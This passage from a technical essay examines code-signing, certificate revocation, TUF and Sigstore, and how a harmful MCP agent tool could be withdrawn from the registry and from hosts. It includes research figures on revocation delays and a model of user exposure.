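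Signatures help investigators even when the name on them is false. Kotzias and colleagues used signature data to group samples into operations, and traced 97 certificates to one business, OutBrowse. Zhao and colleagues found their clusters of near-identical names in the same kind of data. Unsigned programs give investigators less evidence of this kind. In an attack on Ultralytics, a Python project, responders could audit what the attacker had done during and after the incident because the project published with attestations, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. Provenance also keeps out a common type of impostor. Somebody who registers a package under a company's name can't produce an attestation from the company's own repository. SLSA counts this protection, which postmark-mcp's users lacked, as a real benefit of its second level.

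These odds would all change if hosts began to act on them. Black-market demand for certificates came largely from people who wanted to get past SmartScreen, so the reward for signing led to much of the signed malware. Few MCP hosts give tools from verified publishers any advantage today, so a malicious publisher has little reason to get verified. If hosts started to skip confirmation prompts for verified publishers, malicious publishers would have more reason to buy or steal a verified identity, and a low rate of harm measured among verified tools before the change would not reliably predict the rate afterwards.

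## Whether revocation arrives before the harm

Some harmful publishers will pass any identity check, and some honest ones will lose control of their keys. A host then depends on revocation, which can apply to a key, a certificate, a publisher or a single release. The speed of revocation largely determines how many days a harmful tool stays in use, which is *T* in the deterrence condition.

### What a host can stop trusting

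Suppose a thief copies Larkfield's private key and signs a version of `search_notes` that deletes notes. Hosts could respond in four ways, each with a different drawback for honest users.

| What hosts stop trusting | What this stops | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| One release, by its hash | That exact file | Only that release, but the thief can sign another within minutes |
| The certificate | Signatures made under it, either all of them or those after a chosen date | Larkfield's own releases signed in the same period |
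| The key | Everything signed with it, under any certificate | All releases signed with it, and updates until each host has a new key |
| The publisher | Every tool under that name | All of Larkfield's tools, including those the thief never touched |

Blocking a single certificate is easier to evade than blocking its key. Zhao and colleagues found 251 certificates, issued under 89 names in 26 countries, that all contained the same public key. The certificates were used to sign programs from InstallCore, an advertising platform that handled signing for other developers. Blocking the key would take one decision instead of 251.

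Broader revocation harms more legitimate developers and users, because revoking a stolen certificate can disable its owner's genuine software along with the thief's. In the same study, 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft, presumably because their owners hadn't noticed it.

### How the news reaches a client

Certificate authorities announce revocations in two main ways. A certificate revocation list (CRL) contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and clients download the whole list from time to time. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a client queries the authority's server about a single certificate instead of downloading the list.

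Either method can leave the client without an answer, because the server is down or an attacker is blocking the connection. A client that "soft-fails" then treats the certificate as good, so an attacker who can block the check can keep using a revoked certificate. A client that "hard-fails" rejects the program, so an outage at the authority also stops legitimate software. If MCP hosts hard-failed whenever they couldn't reach one central list, an hour's outage could stop agents on all of them, and host makers would be under pressure to turn the check off.

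### Why a signature can outlive its certificate

Certificates expire, but users expect a program they installed two years ago to keep working. Windows solves this with trusted timestamps. When Larkfield signs a release, an independent time-stamping authority certifies the date. A client then accepts the signature if

```
t_issue ≤ t_sign ≤ t_expiry   and   (not revoked  or  t_sign < t_rev)
```

where *t_sign* is the certified signing date and *t_rev* is the date from which the revocation applies. The authority chooses *t_rev*, which may be earlier than the day it announces the revocation.

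Suppose Larkfield's certificate runs from 1 January to 31 December. A thief copies the key in March and signs the harmful version on 10 March, and Larkfield discovers the theft on 1 June. If the authority sets *t_rev* to 1 June, the harmful version will still verify, even after the certificate expires. Setting *t_rev* to 1 January, the issue date, is called hard revocation, and it disables the harmful version along with every release Larkfield signed that year. Any later date is a soft revocation. The right date would be 10 March, but the authority has to know when the thief first used the key.

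Timestamps also require authorities to keep revocation information available indefinitely, since a file signed in 2015 may still be running. Web certificates don't require this, because browsers reject them once they expire.

### The Windows record in 2017

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured how this system worked in practice. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and found 215 revocation lists used only for code signing. A list gives *t_rev* but not the day the authority published the revocation, so they downloaded the lists daily from 16 April to 10 September 2017 and noted when each new entry appeared.

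Industry rules require a certificate authority to start investigating a report of abuse within 24 hours. It must then revoke the certificate within seven days, unless the owner has a reasonable cause for delay. For the 254 newly revoked certificates that the researchers could match to signed malware, the median time from the malware's first detection to the published revocation was 38 days. The mean was 171.4 days, raised by a minority of very slow cases, and the range was one day to 1,553.

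The certificate authorities may not be to blame for the whole delay, though the cause makes no difference to users. The delay was measured from when antivirus companies could detect the malware, which may have been long before anyone told the authority. The figures also leave out certificates that nobody ever revoked.

Authorities also chose wrong dates. Of 891 certificates with soft revocation dates, 45 had a date later than the first malware signature, so 250 malicious files still verified. The largest error was 1,019 days. (The paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files instead, so these counts are approximate.)

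Other failures concerned the delivery of revocation information. The study found 788 certificates that contained no address where a client could check their status, and 13 revocation lists were unreachable throughout. A reseller had let the web address of one of those lists lapse, so anybody could have bought it and published a list that revoked all of the certificates pointing there, or none of them. Another 278 certificates appeared on a list and later disappeared from it. At one authority, this happened because a fault removed certificates when they expired.

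Windows made these failures worse by accepting a program's signature when it couldn't check the certificate (soft-failing), although industry rules called for treating the program as unsigned. Windows also checked the OCSP server first and skipped the revocation list if the server reported the certificate as good. The two sources disagreed on 19 certificates, and Windows accepted malware signed with them. Even when revocation worked, Windows only showed its unknown-publisher warning, which a user could click past.

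The delivery failures affected small shares of the certificates (the 788 are about 0.5%), so delay probably did most of the damage.

### What has changed since

Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked only 2,072 of 11,797 recognised certificates used to sign malware, or 17.56%. A 2017 study found 27 of 111 revoked, or 24%. The 2017 sample is too small to show a decline, but there is no sign of improvement.

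Authorities now use hard revocation far more often for certificates that signed malware. They used it for 941 of the 1,354 revoked certificates whose malware had timestamps. For the other 413, they set a later revocation date, estimating when the abuse began in order to spare honest releases. That date was too late for 322 of them, nearly four in five, which left 2,792 malicious files valid.

Zhao and colleagues also describe "ghost certificates", which an authority can no longer revoke. Revocation lists need signatures too, and Windows by default expects the signature to come from the intermediate certificate that issued the abused one. Once the intermediate certificate expires, some authorities' rules require them to destroy its key. They then cannot sign a revocation that Windows will accept, although timestamped malware still verifies. Of 9,725 unrevoked abused certificates, 3,789 (38.96%)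 met these conditions. The number will grow, because every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

Since 1 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets these rules, has limited new code-signing certificates to 460 days, down from 39 months. This shortens the time in which a thief can make new signatures with a stolen key. It does not affect timestamped files that already exist, and it will have little effect on people who buy certificates under false names. Of the certificates those buyers had obtained, 84.22% already lasted about one year, compared with 29.25% of those on harmless programs.

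Revocation also doesn't stop an abuser from applying again. In one case the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an abuser's first two certificates, effective from their issue dates. The same party then obtained 16 more from Sectigo, which eventually revoked seven of them.

### Planning for a stolen key

Authenticode treats a stolen key as an exception and distributes news of the theft afterwards, whereas The Update Framework (TUF) is designed on the assumption that keys will eventually be stolen. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) presents TUF, which they designed after intrusions at two Linux distributions in August 2008. At Fedora, intruders reached the server that held the signing key, and the project sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruders might have had. At Red Hat, an intruder got several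 malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believes the key itself never leaked, but it had no secure way to withdraw trust from the signed packages.

TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role lists the keys that belong to each role. Its holders keep their keys offline and rarely use them.
- The targets role lists the files users may install, with their hashes and lengths.
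- The snapshot role (originally called the release role) lists the current version of the other metadata files, so that a client can't end up with a mixture from different dates.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. A machine can do this automatically, perhaps once a day. It has nothing to do with Windows' trusted timestamps.

A client that checks for updates starts with the timestamp file, which gives the hash of the snapshot file, and continues from there to the requested tool. At each step it checks the signatures and the expiry date, and it refuses any metadata file older than the copy it already has.

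Roles may also use threshold signatures, which are valid only if at least *t* of *n* key holders sign. With a threshold of two out of three, a thief with one root key cannot sign a valid root file, and the other two holders can sign a new one that removes the stolen key.

| Failure | What handles it |
|---|---|
| A thief has one key of a role with a threshold of two | The threshold |
| A thief has every key of the targets role | Role separation, because the thief also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys |
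| An attacker sends an old file list to bring back a vulnerable version | Rollback protection, because the client refuses older metadata |
| An attacker keeps resending the latest list so that the client misses a fix | Expiry, because the list goes out of date |
| The project knows that a key is stolen | A new root file without that key |
| A thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold | Nothing within TUF |
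| The publisher itself releases harmful code | Nothing, because all the signatures are genuine |

Expiry matters most for revocation. In the Windows system, a client that can't reach an authority's revocation list has to guess whether the failure is harmless. In TUF, metadata expires unless somebody renews it, so a client that stops receiving updates can eventually tell that something is wrong. The client's maker still has to decide what the client does then. The expiry dates also need care, because a timestamp file that is valid for a month lets an attacker hide a fix for up to a month.

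Separating roles only helps if people store the keys separately. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably keep them together, making them about as safe as a single key. The extra data is modest. In their prototype for PyPI, which then had over 8,000 libraries, the compressed snapshot file was 460 KB. The existing installer already downloaded 446 KB of unprotected metadata on each run.

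A directory of agent tools that uses TUF could withdraw a release of `search_notes` by leaving it out of the next targets file. But TUF controls which files a client downloads, and leaves installation to the program that uses it. A host that had already installed the release would need a separate rule to stop running it after the withdrawal.

### Certificates that last ten minutes

Sigstore issues the certificates behind npm's and PyPI's attestations, and each lasts only ten minutes. A verifier uses the public log to check that the signature was made in that time. By the time anyone learns of an attack, the certificate has expired and the publisher has normally discarded the key, so revoking either would achieve nothing.

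A host instead has to withdraw trust from a release or from an identity, such as "Larkfield's release procedure in Larkfield's repository". Removing that identity from the accepted list would block future attacks through the procedure, but would also reject every legitimate release made with it. Blocking particular releases by their hashes leaves the legitimate ones usable, but is safe only once the attacker has lost access to the build. After the TanStack attack, blocking the 84 malicious releases would have been enough once the company had repaired its build system.

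Sigstore therefore removes the problem of old stolen keys, but someone still has to maintain the list of bad releases, and hosts still have to read it.

### Removal from the MCP registry

Removal from the official MCP registry begins when a person notices a problem. When it launched the registry, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited community members to report spam or malicious servers by filing an issue. Model Context Protocol describes takedowns as manual. After a report, the maintainers mark the server "deleted".

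The status change reaches users only if the catalogues that copy the registry pass it on. Model Context Protocol recommends that these catalogues keep each server's status up to date, and notes that they "may prefer to remove" deleted servers. The registry's interface lets a catalogue request only the entries that have changed since a given time, so a daily check would transfer little data. A host could make the same request and compare the results with its installed tools.

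Removal from a registry mainly prevents new installations. The Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy describes what happens to a removed entry, but it includes no notice to hosts and no step that disables installed copies. The registry could hardly disable them itself, since it holds only metadata, while the program is on the user's disk or runs on the operator's machine. Deleting postmark-mcp from npm did not affect installed copies either.

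The maintainers leave vulnerable servers listed, but the publishers may be able to withdraw them. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a code change from February that lets a publisher mark one or all versions as deprecated or deleted and attach a message, for example to recommend a replacement. According to the Model Context Protocol FAQ, publishers still can't do this, so either the FAQ is out of date or the live registry doesn't yet offer the function.

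The design that Model Context Protocol describes allows a deleted server to become active again, and lets anyone with permission to publish change its status, including a thief who has taken over Larkfield's account. A host that acts on these labels should therefore stop a tool automatically when its status becomes "deleted", but ask the user before restarting it.

### Local packages and remote servers

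Gaire and colleagues note that people often confuse local programs with remote MCP servers and so misjudge what a server can reach. Local programs and remote servers also need different kinds of revocation.

A local package is a fixed file with a hash, so a host can block only the harmful version. But copies run on different machines, and each host has to receive the revocation, stop the running process, and refuse to start a new one. Blocking the package also will not remove anything the malicious code may have installed elsewhere on the computer.

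Revoking a release does little against a remote server, because hosts have no file to block and Larkfield could restore a withdrawn version the same afternoon. Hosts would have to distrust the address or the company instead. Once they decide to, they can act quickly, because every call goes through the host. If the host runs in its maker's data centre, as a web-based chat service does, the maker can cut off the server for all users at once, whether or not they have updated anything.

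Cutting the connection doesn't retrieve notes that the operator already holds. It also may not cancel the access tokens that users have given the server for other services, such as email. Unless those services revoke the tokens, the operator can keep using them without the agent.

### A thousand installations

Take a local tool with 1,000 installations that turns harmful on day 0. Somebody discovers this on day 10, and a registry publishes the revocation on the same day. Hosts that check the registry do so at evenly spread times and stop the tool as soon as they learn the news. One installation-day is one copy of the harmful tool in use for one day. The exposure is

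```
exposure = N × (D + L + C/2)
```

where *N* is the number of installations, *D* the days until discovery, *L* the days from discovery to published revocation, and *C* the days between checks. On average a host waits half an interval before its next check. Hosts that never check have no upper limit, so the table stops at day 100.

| Hosts check | Before discovery | After discovery | Total by day 100 |
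|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| Weekly | 10,000 | 3,500 | 13,500 |
| Never | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from checking at all. Moving from no checks to weekly ones saves 86,500 installation-days, and moving from weekly to daily saves another 3,000. Finding the harm on day 5 instead of day 10 would save 5,000, which is more than continuous checks could save over weekly ones.

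The assumption that revocation follows on the day of discovery is optimistic. If revocation took 38 days, the median in *The Broken Shield*, the total would be 48,500 installation-days with daily checks and 51,500 with weekly ones, so how often hosts check would make little difference.

Soft failure also increases exposure. If 100 of the 1,000 hosts couldn't reach the registry and carried on anyway, they would account for 9,000 installation-days after discovery by day 100. The total with daily checks would rise from 10,500 to 19,450.

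If a host can centrally cut off a remote server, the exposure after discovery would be close to zero, but the 10,000 installation-days before discovery would remain. Counting installation-days also treats all days alike, which suits a tool that copies each day's mail but not one that steals a password file in its first hour.

### Finding the harm first

None of these mechanisms starts until somebody notices the harm, and a signature doesn't help anybody notice it. Samuel and colleagues leave detection out of TUF's scope. Even on Windows, where large companies constantly search for malware, Zhao and colleagues found an average of 50.83 days between the signing of a malicious file and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. For stolen keys, the average was 66.04 days. If the tool in the example went unnoticed for 51 days, its users would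 accumulate 51,000 installation-days before revocation could begin.

Much abuse may never come to light. Kim and colleagues estimated how much by a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If one source knows *n₁* abused certificates, another knows *n₂*, and *p* appear in both, the estimated total is

```
N = (n₁ × n₂) / p
```

If the two sources list 200 and 150 certificates and 50 appear in both, the estimate is 600, although together they list only 300. Using data from Symantec, then a leading antivirus company, and VirusTotal, the researchers estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates had been used to sign malware, depending on the week. The estimate was about 2.7 times the number found in the two sources combined. The researchers treat it as a lower bound because security companies share samples, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

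Tool registries have much less detection than this. The Model Context Protocol registry doesn't scan code, and community reporting is one of the measures still under consideration.

Signatures do help investigators once somebody has made the first discovery. Kim and colleagues would also require publishers to record every file they sign in a public log. An authority could then find the date of the first bad signature, which it needs to set *t_rev* correctly. Larkfield could also notice a release it never made, possibly before the release had harmed anyone. If Larkfield had turned dishonest, somebody else would have to monitor the log, as with a log of tool definitions.
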